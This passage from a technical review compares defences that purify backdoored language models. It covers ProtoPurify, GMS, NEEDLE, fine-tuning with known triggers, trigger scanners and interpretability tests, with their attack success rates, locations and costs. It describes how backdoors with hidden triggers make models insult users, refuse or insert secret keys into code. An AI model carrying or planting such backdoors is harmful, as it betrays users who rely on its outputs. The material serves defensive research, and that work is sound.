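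However, the larger pool removed backdoors about as well without any clue about the attack, and it preserved more accuracy. (The paper's second set of accuracy figures for SST-2 is lower, but still above those for the ten matched vectors.) Knowing the attack therefore helped about as much as having 40 more vectors. That matters to a defender who has no vectors yet, since each one takes two training runs. A service that already has the full pool may gain little from knowing the attack. Comparing 50 matched vectors with 50 mixed ones would show whether it does, but Chen and colleagues don't report such a test.

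### Knowing the likely task

A defender who knows the model's task can add vectors from similar data to the pool. The table shows Chen and colleagues' full results with and without such vectors, using stand-ins for Emotion and SST-2.

| Stand-in for | Measure | Before purification | Task unknown | Task known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | ASR | 98.1% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Emotion | Clean accuracy | 55.2% | 50.1% | 54.1% |
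| SST-2 | ASR | 82.2% | 16.5% | 13.1% |
| SST-2 | Clean accuracy | 90.8% | 84.6% | 87.9% |

The larger benefit of knowing the task may be in accuracy. Purification lowered accuracy on Emotion by 5.1 points when the task was unknown and by 1.1 when it was known. On SST-2, the drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.9.

These gains are smaller than those from knowing the attack, but the two tests aren't comparable. The attack test started from a weak defence with only ten vectors, which left more room for improvement.

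The task is probably the easiest clue for a service to get, because customers usually know what their model is for, though some may not want to say. Using the clue is harder, because the service must train new pairs of models if the pool has no vectors from a similar task.

### Knowing which examples are poisoned

GMS normally guesses which training examples are clean and which are poisoned. Tong and colleagues replaced the guesses with the true sets for a BadNet model trained on SST-2:

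| "Clean" set | Poisoned set | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed | Guessed | 3.2% | 93.6% |
| True | Guessed | 4.3% | 92.7% |
| Guessed | True | 4.1% | 94.9% |
| True | True | 4.3% | 95.6% |

A clean model has an ASR of 4.1% on this test, so removal had nothing left to gain. With both true sets, accuracy matched a model that never had a backdoor. Most of the gain seems to come from identifying the poisoned examples. The true clean set alone did slightly worse than the guess, but the 0.9-point difference is only about eight of the 872 test sentences.

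Another test supports this reading. When the defender had only clean examples, GMS still removed the backdoor, with an ASR of 4.7%, but accuracy was 88.3%, no better than using the proxy model alone. Without poisoned examples, GMS can't identify which of the suspect model's matrices are safe to restore.

### NEEDLE: removing a backdoor with a known trigger

NEEDLE, the method of Kim and colleagues, edits the weights using the difference that a known trigger makes to the activations.

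The difficulty is that the activations behind a backdoor overlap with those behind refusal, the model's habit of declining harmful requests. Deleting the backdoor carelessly also weakens refusal. NEEDLE therefore has four steps:

1. **Find the backdoor direction.** The defender takes 100 ordinary prompts and adds the trigger to a copy of each. At each layer, they average the activations over the model's answers, which gives μₜ with the trigger and μₒ without it. They take the difference d = μₜ − μₒ and subtract the part that points along μₒ:

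   b = d − (μₒᵀd ÷ ‖μₒ‖²) μₒ.

   They then scale b to length 1.
2. **Find the refusal directions.** The defender compares 100 answers in which the model refused a harmful request with 100 in which it complied. The average difference gives the main refusal direction. Three more directions capture how individual pairs differ from that average. These four directions form the columns of a matrix R.
3. **Edit the weights.** The defender takes the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions,

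   u = b − R Rᵀb,

   and changes each matrix W that writes a layer's results into the activation:

   W₁ = W − u(bᵀW) ÷ ‖u‖².

   This is called weight orthogonalisation. Afterwards bᵀW₁ = 0, so the matrix can no longer write anything along the backdoor direction. Since u is at right angles to every column of R, what the matrix writes along the refusal directions stays the same.
4. **Correct the drift.** NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. Each edit changes the inputs of later layers, so refusal can still shift. After each layer, the defender measures the shift and uses ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to fit a small correction:

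   W₂ = W₁ + VC.

   Here C holds the fitted coefficients, and the columns of V are the refusal directions, adjusted so that they add nothing along b.

A two-dimensional example shows what the third step does. Let the refusal direction be (1, 0) and the backdoor direction b be (0.6, 0.8). If a layer outputs (2, 3) for some prompt, the component of that output along b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6.

Simply subtracting that component gives

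(2, 3) − 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.16, 0.12).

The backdoor component is gone, but the refusal component has also fallen from 2 to −0.16. NEEDLE uses u = (0, 0.8) instead, with ‖u‖² = 0.64:

(2, 3) − (0, 0.8) × 3.6 ÷ 0.64 = (2, −1.5).

The component along b is now 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and the refusal component is still 2. This requires a larger change, 4.5 instead of 3.6. The more the backdoor overlaps with refusal, the shorter u becomes and the larger the change has to be.

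### How well NEEDLE works

NEEDLE reduced the mean ASR to 1.67% on Gemma-3-4B and 5.00% on Qwen3-4B, and lowered benchmark scores by less than 1% on average. It also worked on one backdoor in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model (0.5% ASR) and on two models backdoored through full fine-tuning instead of LoRA (5% and 2% ASR).

Backdoors that cause refusals were the hardest to remove. Their ASR was 0% and 6.5% on Gemma, but 11.5% and 15.5% on Qwen. These backdoors also overlap most with ordinary refusal. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap as a cosine averaged over the edited layers, and found 0.62 on Gemma and 0.86 on Qwen, compared with less than 0.2 for the code backdoors, which NEEDLE removed completely. They also had to change the first step for refusal backdoors, using the same normal answer after both versions of each prompt, because comparing refusals with normal answers would mostly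 have measured refusal itself.

Kim and colleagues used a Gemma model with an insult backdoor to test how much protecting refusal helps. The last column gives the rise in harmful answers compared with the backdoored model.

| Version of NEEDLE | ASR | Rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No protection of refusal | 5.5% | 14.0 points |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0% | 11.6 points |
| Four directions protected, no correction | 2.0% | 6.7 points |
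| Full method | 3.0% | 5.8 points |

Ignoring refusal made the side effect more than twice as large. On Qwen, the side effect was a rise of 12.8 points without protection and 4.0 with the full method. Most of the benefit comes from protecting four directions. The correction in the fourth step reduced harmful answers by less than one point, or about seven of 749 prompts, so it may not be worth the extra complexity.

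The choice of layers also matters. Editing all 34 layers removed this backdoor completely, but it increased the drop in benchmark scores from 0.2% to about 4%.

### Fine-tuning with the known trigger

Comparing overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT) with plain fine-tuning gives a cleaner measure of how much knowing the trigger helps. NEEDLE doesn't allow such a comparison, because it doesn't work without a trigger. In OSFT, the defender inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts, keeps the correct answers, and fine-tunes the model on them. Kim and colleagues used the same 100 examples and training settings for both methods, so the trigger is the only difference. The table averages their results over two models and two triggers.

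| Backdoor's behaviour | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, OSFT | ASR, NEEDLE | Harmful answers, OSFT | Harmful answers, NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 6.5% | 0.3% | 1.6% | −9.3 points | −3.9 points |
| Refusals | 97.9% | 0.5% | 8.4% | +16.8 points | +4.4 points |
| Secret key in code | 97.6% | 87.8% | 0% | +6.6 points | −0.2 points |

Knowing the trigger helps much more for some backdoors than for others. It lowered the ASR by 97 points for refusals but by only 10 for code. For insults, it could help little because plain fine-tuning had already removed most of the backdoor.

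OSFT removed the refusal backdoors more thoroughly than NEEDLE, but it also made the models much more likely to answer harmful requests. On one Qwen model, the share of harmful answers rose from 4% to 23%. Some increase may be unavoidable, because a backdoor that causes refusals can also suppress harmful answers.

The comparison on code is less fair than it looks. Kim and colleagues describe OSFT as having the same trigger knowledge as NEEDLE. But NEEDLE also used coding prompts to find the backdoor direction, while OSFT trained on general instructions, which rarely ask for code. OSFT might have done much better with coding examples. A defender who has the trigger could find out which prompts activate the backdoor by testing the trigger on several kinds.

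### Editing the link between trigger and response

ROME, a 2022 editing technique, corrects single facts in a language model. It makes a small change to one MLP layer so that the model gives a new response to a certain input. A later version, MEMIT, can edit many facts at once.

Chen and colleagues explain that ROME can also remove a backdoor, but only if the defender supplies pairs of the triggered behaviour and the desired one. For a rare-word trigger in a sentiment classifier, this is easy: the defender lists positive reviews containing the word and asks for the label "positive" instead of "negative". For a backdoor that writes insecure code, there are countless bad answers and no single correct one. (Chen and colleagues' own comparison table nevertheless lists ROME as not needing to know the attacker's output.)

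ROME also assumes that the backdoor sits in one place, but Li and Kim found that backdoors in Llama-2 were spread over many layers. Chen and colleagues didn't include ROME in their experiments, so its value as a purifier is mostly theoretical.

### Where the trigger comes from

A user who reports strange behaviour may give the defender a prompt that contains the trigger. The defender can then delete words one at a time until the behaviour stops. This should work even for a composite trigger, because removing either part would switch the backdoor off.

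Without a report, the defender has to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, and works roughly as follows:

1. The defender gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce complete poisoned examples, including the trigger.
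2. The defender groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. The defender cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and places each one before ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to have three effects. The rest of the prompt pays it little attention, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the normal one. Each candidate gets a score that combines these effects.

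The memorisation can be strong. In tests on 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models, the training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger.

According to AI News, the scanner recovered working triggers for most of the models with a backdoor that writes vulnerable code, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A sample that small rules out only false-alarm rates above about 21% at 95% confidence, and a service that receives mostly clean models would need a much lower rate.

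The scanner looks only for fixed strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned data. An attack such as BadEdit, which changes the weights directly, may leave fewer poisoned examples for the model to leak.

Triggers that are topics are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model leaks examples of its trigger, using a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The sampling procedure was simpler than the full scanner, but the result suggests that defenders can't rely on such triggers to leak.

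Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the bad behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the activations that produced the behaviour, then compared these changes with interpretable features. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

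### When the clue is wrong or incomplete

A reconstructed trigger doesn't have to be exact to be useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random parts of a five-token trigger. On a small Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also bring out harmful responses.

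NEEDLE should tolerate this kind of error fairly well because it measures the model's answers, and any string that reliably activates the backdoor ought to give a similar direction. OSFT may be more vulnerable, because the model could learn to ignore one string and still respond to its variants. Kim and colleagues used the exact trigger, so both expectations are untested.

A string that doesn't activate the backdoor, such as only one of the two words in a composite trigger, is a bigger problem. The model's answers with and without that string would be almost the same, so their difference would be mostly noise. NEEDLE would still scale that difference to length 1 and delete it from the weights, which could harm the model and leave the backdoor in place. The defender can avoid this by first checking that the suspected trigger changes the model's behaviour.

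Rougher clues about a backdoor are harder to check. When Li and Kim prepared BD-VAX with insult backdoors, it left a refusal backdoor largely working. Chen and colleagues did not report how well ProtoPurify works with vectors from the wrong attack, which a defender would need to know before acting on a suspicion.

If p is the chance that the clue is right, using it lowers the expected ASR only when

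p > (ASR with a wrong clue − ASR with no clue) ÷ (ASR with a wrong clue − ASR with a right clue).

For the composite attack on Emotion, ten random vectors left an ASR of 37.2%, and ten matched to the attack left 6.7%. If ten vectors matched to the wrong attack left 60%, the defender would need to be at least 43% sure of the attack for matched vectors to do better on average than random ones. The full pool of 50 vectors left 6.3% without any clue about the attack, so if the defender could use all 50, narrowing the choice to ten would not be worth the risk.

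## What does a purification method reveal about the backdoor?

Information about the backdoor can improve purification, and some methods produce this information themselves. They may identify the trigger or the attacker's intended output, locate the backdoor in the model, or explain how it works. Papers call all of this interpretability, but each kind of information has a different use and needs a different test.

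| What the method reveals | Use for a defender | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger or attacker's output | Confirm the backdoor, measure the attack success rate (ASR), search old prompts | Put the trigger into new prompts and see whether the behaviour appears |
| Location | Limit the repair to that part | Disable only that part and compare with a random part of the same size |
| Mechanism | Foresee side effects and variants of the attack | Predict the result of a new intervention, then carry it out |

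*Plato's Form* grades methods by how far they reveal the mechanism, but its evidence for ProtoPurify is about location.

### Naming the trigger

*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method, BTU, for users whose training set may be poisoned. BTU trains only the model's word vectors on that set and flags the tokens whose vectors move furthest, because a model learns a trigger faster than it learns the real task. On BERT, the vectors of trigger words moved almost 0.1 further than those of other words when only the vectors could change, but only 0.01 further when the whole model could change.

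BTU produces a list of suspicious tokens without identifying which ones are triggers. In each of three rounds, it flags the top "α%" of BERT's 30,522 tokens, with α set to 0.05. That is about 15 tokens per round if α means 0.05%, or about 1,500 if it means 5%. When the trigger is a style or sentence structure, the list can contain only words that often accompany it, such as "when" and "if".

BTU then replaces the parts of the flagged vectors that changed most with values from the padding token, which carries no meaning. For a backdoor triggered by a common phrase, this lowered the ASR from 100% to 5.5%. Jiang and colleagues also tried resetting the flagged vectors to their values in the original pretrained model, but the ASR stayed at 99.88%. The rest of the model had evidently learned to respond to the phrase's ordinary vectors. BTU found the trigger and kept the model from recognizing it,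 but most of the backdoor was outside the flagged vectors.

A defender who already has a triggered input can use attribution, which estimates how much each token contributed to the output. In *MetaBackdoor*'s test, attribution singled out the rare word "cf" in a classic backdoor. For a backdoor triggered by input length, it gave higher scores to ordinary words around and after the length limit, and blocking those words would achieve nothing.

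A defender who has the training data can also look for the examples that planted the backdoor. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests this on a backdoor with an ASR of 80.9%, using TracIn, which uses gradients to estimate how much each training example pushed the model towards a given output. When examples were ranked by their influence on the model's score for the answer, 94.7% of the top 5% were poisoned. Removing the top 10% cut the ASR to about 5%, with little change in clean accuracy. Ranking by influence on the loss over the whole response was much less accurate, so the method works best when the defender knows which answer to look for.

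### Testing a location by intervention

Activation patching is a common test of whether a part of a model causes a behaviour. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as more rigorous than methods that only assign importance scores, because it changes the computation instead of just observing it. The tester runs the model on a prompt with the trigger and saves the activation of one part, such as an attention head. They then run a similar prompt without the trigger, replace that part's activation with the saved one, and measure

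Δ = log P(attacker's output, with the saved activation) − log P(attacker's output, without it).

If patching one head raises the probability of the attacker's first word from 1% to 10%, Δ is ln 10, or about 2.3. A head that plays no role gives a Δ near zero.

To repair the model, a defender also needs the reverse test, disabling the part to see whether the ASR falls. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this by training an on/off switch for every neuron, using 100 examples and the known trigger. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

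| Backdoor | Neurons removed | ASR, same dataset | ASR, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals after a phrase | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% |
| Harmful answers after "cf" | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
| Wrong labels for poetic style | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% |

The general knowledge score fell by only 1.5 to 3.3 points. The style trigger was harder to isolate, at least on Llama. On Qwen3-8B, its attack success rate fell to 10.9% on the same dataset and 6.6% on the new one.

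A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that the model is broken. One failed variant of SafeSeek also brought the ASR to 0%, but the model's score on school mathematics fell from 72.5% to 0%, and its general knowledge score fell to 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

They also looked for a set of neurons that could run the backdoor alone. In Llama, they found one that contains about 1.7% of the neurons and has an ASR of 100%. They conclude that the backdoor occupies a compact circuit separate from the model's normal abilities. Their overlap figures don't support this, because the figures imply that nearly all of that 1.7% is still in the cleaned model. The neurons whose removal stops the backdoor are therefore mostly different from the ones that can run it alone, and the cleaned model may still contain much of what is needed to run the backdoor.

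### ProtoPurify's backdoor signals

Chen and colleagues averaged ProtoPurify's backdoor signals, which measure how strongly a weight change matches the prototype, for clean models and for models backdoored by the composite attack (CBA) and BadEdit.

| Part of the model | Clean | CBA | BadEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matrices | 0.491 ± 0.147 | 0.540 ± 0.102 | 2.108 ± 0.128 |
| Attention | 0.561 ± 0.187 | 0.565 ± 0.149 | 2.151 ± 0.151 |
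| MLP | 0.398 ± 0.006 | 0.505 ± 0.030 | 2.051 ± 0.133 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that such figures may help diagnose a backdoor and give some indication of the kind of attack. For CBA, the overall average is weak evidence, because the gap of 0.049 between the clean and backdoored averages is a third of the clean standard deviation. If the figures describe normally distributed variation between models, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would misclassify about four in ten models of either kind.

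That probably makes the signal look worse than it is. The overall average is the plain mean of seven kinds of weight matrix. In clean models, two of them (the query and output matrices of attention) score about 0.75, while the other five score about 0.4. Most of the ±0.147 seems to come from this difference and not from variation between models. The three kinds of MLP matrix score about the same, and for them the gap is 0.107, more than three times the larger of the two standard deviations. This gap looks more usable, but Chen and colleagues don't say how many models they averaged, and they didn't test a cut-off on new models.

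BadEdit's signal is 1.617 above the clean average, compared with 0.049 for CBA. Chen and colleagues describe BadEdit's effect as roughly two orders of magnitude larger than CBA's, but these figures make it only about 33 times larger.

Even this gap is hard to interpret, because the signal depends on the size of the prototype as well as the suspect model. Doubling the prototype's size would double every signal. ProtoPurify picks a prototype for each model, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether they used the same one for all three averages.

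They also conclude from the CBA figures that backdoors sit mainly in the MLPs, where the signal rises about 27 times as much as in attention. The ratio is this high because changes within attention mostly cancel out. The signal rises by 0.045 and 0.040 in the key and value matrices and falls by 0.019 and 0.048 in the query and output matrices. The average absolute change in attention is 0.038, and the change in the MLPs is less than three times as large. For BadEdit, the signal rises almost equally in attention and the MLPs, by 1.590 and 1.653, although BadEdit adapts techniques that edit MLPs.

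These are all correlations. ProtoPurify's edit lowers the attack success rate, but it changes both attention and MLP matrices in most layers, so its success doesn't show which type mattered. Editing only the MLP matrices in one copy of a model and only the attention matrices in another would test this directly. Chen and colleagues leave editing the two types at different strengths to future work.

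### Do backdoors sit in attention or in MLPs?

Lamparth and Reuel, in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), were the first to identify MLPs as the most important part of the backdoor mechanism. They studied small models, with up to 355 million parameters, and found that the early MLPs mattered most.

The backdoor that Li and Kim studied in Llama-2-7B-Chat was more redundant. To remove it, they had to undo the changes to at least 12 consecutive MLPs. When they also undid the changes to attention in the same layers, four to six layers were enough. They infer that the MLPs store the link between trigger and response, while attention amplifies the trigger's signal.

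Li and Kim go further and claim that any single changed MLP can activate the backdoor. That is hard to reconcile with their result that undoing the changes to 12 of the model's 32 MLPs removed the backdoor, even though the other 20 were still changed. They also report these tests only as "persists" or "eliminated", without success rates, so readers can't tell whether the backdoor was partly weakened.

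Evidence that backdoors rely on specific attention heads comes mostly from classifiers, where, according to Li and Kim, a few heads often link the trigger to the backdoor behavior. PURE prunes heads but is a poor test of this because it also fine-tunes the model. Yu and colleagues provide a better test in a chat model, where removing 3.6% of the attention heads lowered the ASR of their refusal backdoor from 100% to 6.6%, or to 14.4% on a new dataset.

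This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and Kim. Removing a head blocks every signal that passes through it, including those it could carry before the attack. Undoing the attack's changes to a head leaves those older abilities in place, and a head in an unattacked model can pass on an unusual word. A part of the model can therefore be essential to the backdoor even if the attack stored nothing there.

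### Backdoors that reuse normal abilities

Some of the most detailed causal evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. One sequence of three Latin words makes a model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun et al., 2026) patched the attention heads of three Gaperon models one at a time, using made-up Latin phrases as a control. It then compared the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for continuing a text in its own language. Depending on the model and language, three to six heads were on both lists, far more than chance would explain. The trigger's signal formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers.

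For German, removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting the correct continuation, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, it had no significant effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest this is because the models saw so much French in training that it is a default for them.

Kim and colleagues found an overlap between backdoors and refusal, which suggests that at least some harmful backdoors also reuse existing parts of the model. Searching for abnormal parts could miss such backdoors, and deleting the parts they use would damage normal behaviour.

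In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller units in the same models by training sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. The researchers tested separately whether a feature detects the trigger and whether it controls the behaviour.

Features that detected the trigger often did not control the backdoor behavior. In the model with 8 billion parameters, one attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly. But removing attention features did not reduce how often the model switched to French, and adding one made the model continue only 1% of ordinary prompts in French. The features that controlled the switch were in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Removing a few of them cut the rate of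 switching from 82% to 3%, and adding one made the model continue 89% of ordinary prompts in French.

For German, removing residual features lowered the rate of switching from 92% to 0%, but adding one hardly ever produced German. A feature near the end of the model was often active when the model was about to write French, but removing it and similar features didn't lower the rate, which was 71% before and 77% after. The feature probably just reflected a switch that earlier layers had already determined.

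Any method that deletes whatever reacts most strongly to the trigger may remove a good detector and leave the backdoor working.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger, to imitate an audit by someone who doesn't know it. Some features still made more than 90% of ordinary prompts continue in French or German. But the removal test was meaningless, because passing activations through these autoencoders had already reduced the triggered rate to 16% for French and 0% for German. The simulated audit also wasn't fully blind, because they still used triggered prompts to select the features. An auditor without the trigger might find a way to make the model write French and never learn that a Latin phrase does the same.

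An earlier study by Kulumba and colleagues, summarised in *LLM Forensics*, comes closest to explaining a whole backdoor. In the backdoor that switches the model's output to French, early attention heads combine the trigger's tokens at its last position. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary tests for language don't detect, and the final MLP turns it into a preference for French words. Disrupting the activations at that last position can stop the switch, as this explanation predicts, but it also damages normal abilities, so even a good explanation doesn't guarantee a repair without side effects.

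### Can a backdoor be one direction and still be spread out?

Kim and colleagues found that a single direction largely captures a backdoor, while Li and Kim found the backdoor spread redundantly over many MLPs. The two findings are compatible, because the direction describes activations and the redundancy describes weights. Every layer adds its results to the residual stream, so the final activation is

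h = h₀ + W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W_Lz_L,

where h₀ is the activation that enters the first layer, zₗ is what layer l has computed and Wₗ is the matrix that writes the result. (Attention and MLPs each have their own such matrix, which this formula combines for simplicity.) The strength of the activation along a backdoor direction b is then

bᵀh = bᵀh₀ + bᵀW₁z₁ + bᵀW₂z₂ + … + bᵀW_Lz_L.

Many layers can contribute to the same direction. Suppose 20 layers each add 0.5 along b, for a total of 10, and the backdoor works whenever the total is above 5. Disabling any eight layers leaves 6, so the backdoor still works, while disabling 12 leaves 4 and stops it. A sum also doesn't depend on the order of its terms, which would fit the backdoor surviving when Li and Kim shuffled the changes among layers.

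NEEDLE overcomes the redundancy by editing many layers, so its success doesn't imply that the backdoor is in one place. The direction also isn't specific to the backdoor, because it overlaps with refusal, and most of that overlap lies outside the main refusal direction.

This explanation still needs a test, because Li and Kim worked mainly with Llama-2 while Kim and colleagues used Gemma and Qwen. One test could measure each layer's contribution along b in a model where undoing a few layers fails. If many layers contribute similar amounts, both findings would hold for the same backdoor.

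### Does an opaque method lose anything a user needs?

A user who knows the trigger can check whether a repair worked by measuring the attack success rate (ASR) and running benchmarks, so they lose little by using a method such as plain fine-tuning, which reveals nothing about the backdoor.

A user without the trigger needs an explanation more than one who has it, but can't get the best evidence, because SafeSeek, activation patching and the tests on Gaperon all relied on triggered prompts. ProtoPurify's signals are available without the trigger, but nobody has shown that they locate the backdoor correctly. An interpretable method therefore gives this user a plausible account of the repair but doesn't prove that it worked.

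An opaque purification method such as fine-tuning doesn't reveal the trigger or the attacker's output. A firm that has used a backdoored model for months may want to search its records for prompts that activated the backdoor, or find the poisoned examples before it trains another model on the same data. Both tasks require knowing something about the trigger or the output.

However, the purification method doesn't have to supply this information itself. A defender can deploy the fine-tuned model and keep a copy of the original to investigate. If they later discover the trigger, they can restore the original weights in the fine-tuned model one group at a time and see which groups bring the backdoor back.

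## How much computing time does purification take?

A defender can spend computing time at three points. Preparation happens once, before any suspect model arrives, while per-model work happens for each model submitted. Per-query overhead slows every answer the model gives afterwards.

If preparation takes P minutes and serves M models, each model takes t minutes, and each of its Q later queries takes δ minutes longer, the total for one model is

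P ÷ M + t + Q × δ.

| Method | Preparation | Work per model | Overhead per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, CROW, BEEAR | Collecting examples | A training run | None |
| W2SDefense | Training a small clean teacher | A LoRA training run | None |
| Wanda | None | Forward passes, then pruning | None |
| GMS | Finding or training a proxy | A search over many candidate models | None |
| BD-VAX | None | About a dozen short training runs, then a repair | None |
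| Lethe | None | Training a clean model, then merging | Definitions in every prompt |
| NEEDLE | None | Finding the trigger, then forward passes and an edit | None |
| ProtoPurify | Training pairs of models | Comparing and editing weights | None |
| CleanGen | Training a reference model | None | A second model checks each answer |

Some per-model work can be shared across models. A user with one suspect model would train Lethe's clean model for that model alone, but a service that receives ten models with the same base and task could train it once for all ten.

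### Checking the "hundreds of minutes"

In *Plato's Form*, Chen and colleagues say that ProtoPurify takes 5 to 10 minutes per model, while fine-tuning, NAD and Lethe typically take hundreds of minutes. They cite *Lethe* for the longer times. The cost table in *Lethe* roughly supports the claim for fine-tuning and NAD, but it lists only 19 to 34 minutes for Lethe.

| Method | Minutes per model | Measured in |
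|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 153–227 | *Lethe* |
| NAD | 160–183 | *Lethe* |
| Editing with ROME | 39–49 | *Lethe* |
| Fine-pruning | 27–38 | *Lethe* |
| Lethe | 19–34 | *Lethe* |
| BEEAR | 18–32 | *Lethe* |
| Wanda | 12–18 | *Lethe* |
| ProtoPurify | 5–10 | *Plato's Form* |
| CROW | 2.2–2.4 | CROW's own paper |

The *Lethe* figures are for Llama-2 and cover two attacks on a classifier and three on a chat model. ProtoPurify ran on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a machine with an 80 GB A100 GPU. The CROW figures are for models with 7 billion parameters on a 40 GB A100.

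The comparison between Lethe and fine-pruning is fairly even because both train on 10% of the clean data, but the comparison with plain fine-tuning and NAD is less even. Chen and colleagues attribute Lethe's shorter time to LoRA, the small amount of data and a fast merging method, so the long times reflect a heavy training run and don't show that training is always slow.

Min and colleagues trained with CROW on 100 examples for five passes, which took two minutes. CROW runs the model forwards and backwards twice at each step, while plain fine-tuning does so once. Plain fine-tuning on the same examples should therefore take less than two minutes, which is about 1% of the time in *Lethe*'s table. However, such light training often leaves the backdoor working, so the training time means little without the resulting attack success rate (ASR).

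Small differences between papers are not reliable either. Wanda only runs the model forwards and deletes weights, yet in *Lethe* it took at least five times as long as CROW's training. Differences in hardware or software, or timing that includes loading the model, probably explain much of this. ProtoPurify is clearly faster than a three-hour fine-tuning run, but nothing in these figures suggests it is faster than CROW.

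The reported times also leave out some of a defender's work, such as tuning settings and testing the purified model. Min and colleagues tried five values of CROW's smoothness setting α on CodeLlama-7B, which at 2.24 minutes a run adds up to about 11 minutes. In *Lethe*, running the test prompts after most defences took 12 to 16 minutes for the classifier and 38 to 48 minutes for the chat model. A service that tests every model before returning it could spend longer on the test than on ProtoPurify's edit.

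Zeng and colleagues propose BEEAR as a standard step before any model's release, whether or not it has a backdoor. BEEAR takes about half an hour per model, so computing time would hardly be an obstacle.

### Why "training or no training" is too coarse

*Plato's Form* gives CROW a lower grade for runtime efficiency than ProtoPurify because CROW trains each submitted model, even though CROW takes about two minutes and ProtoPurify takes 5 to 10. One-shot editing gets the higher grade by definition, but in *Lethe*, editing with ROME took longer than BEEAR, which uses training.

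A search can also take longer than a short training run. GMS took four minutes on RoBERTa-large (about 355 million parameters). If the time grows in proportion to model size, the same search would take about 80 minutes on a model with 7 billion parameters. BD-VAX would share CROW's lower grade, even though it fine-tunes about a dozen copies of the suspect model.

The distinction makes more sense for memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 GB. Full fine-tuning with Adam, the usual training algorithm, also stores gradients and running averages, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB, too much for an 80 GB GPU. LoRA avoids most of this extra memory because it trains few parameters. Min and colleagues ran CROW with LoRA on a 40 GB GPU for models with 13 billion parameters, whose weights alone take up 26 GB. The choice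 between LoRA and full fine-tuning can affect memory use more than whether a method trains at all.

Defenders could compare methods more easily if papers reported:

- GPU-minutes (minutes multiplied by the number of GPUs) and the type of GPU, separately for preparation and for each model
- peak memory, which decides whether the defender's hardware can run the method at all
- the number of clean examples and of passes over them
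- the added delay per query

### When does ProtoPurify's preparation pay off?

Preparation pays off once the time saved on all the models exceeds the time spent in advance:

break-even number of models = preparation time ÷ (time per model with the other method − time per model with ProtoPurify).

As an illustration, assume that every training run takes 60 minutes. At two runs for each of the 50 vectors that Chen and colleagues recommend, one dataset needs 100 runs, or 6,000 minutes, and five datasets need 30,000. If ProtoPurify takes 10 minutes per model, the break-even number depends heavily on the alternative:

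| Alternative | Minutes per model | Saving per model | Break-even, one dataset | Break-even, five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | 200 | 190 | 32 models | 158 models |
| Lethe | 26 | 16 | 375 models | 1,875 models |
| CROW | 2 | None | Never | Never |

The 26 minutes for Lethe are its average over the five tests.

These numbers are per base model, because each base model needs its own pool. A pool stops being useful when customers move to a newer base model.

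The saving may also be small in absolute terms, since a service that receives 100 models a day would need two GPUs for Lethe and one for ProtoPurify. The main reason to build a pool instead of using Lethe is therefore to work without clean data from the customer's task, rather than to purify models faster.

A defender could build the pool in less computing time by reusing clean models. ProtoPurify trains a new clean model for every simulated attack, but attacks with the same dataset and training settings could share one. If all 50 attacks shared one, the pool would take 51 training runs instead of 100. But any quirk of the shared model would then appear in all 50 vectors, and averaging would no longer remove it.

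Using fewer vectors also reduces computing time. Chen and colleagues varied the number of vectors per prototype from 1 to 50. Results became more stable as the number grew, and with 50 vectors the attack success rate was below 10% and clean accuracy was above 90%. They describe 50 as enough for most cases, although the test doesn't show whether more vectors would work better.

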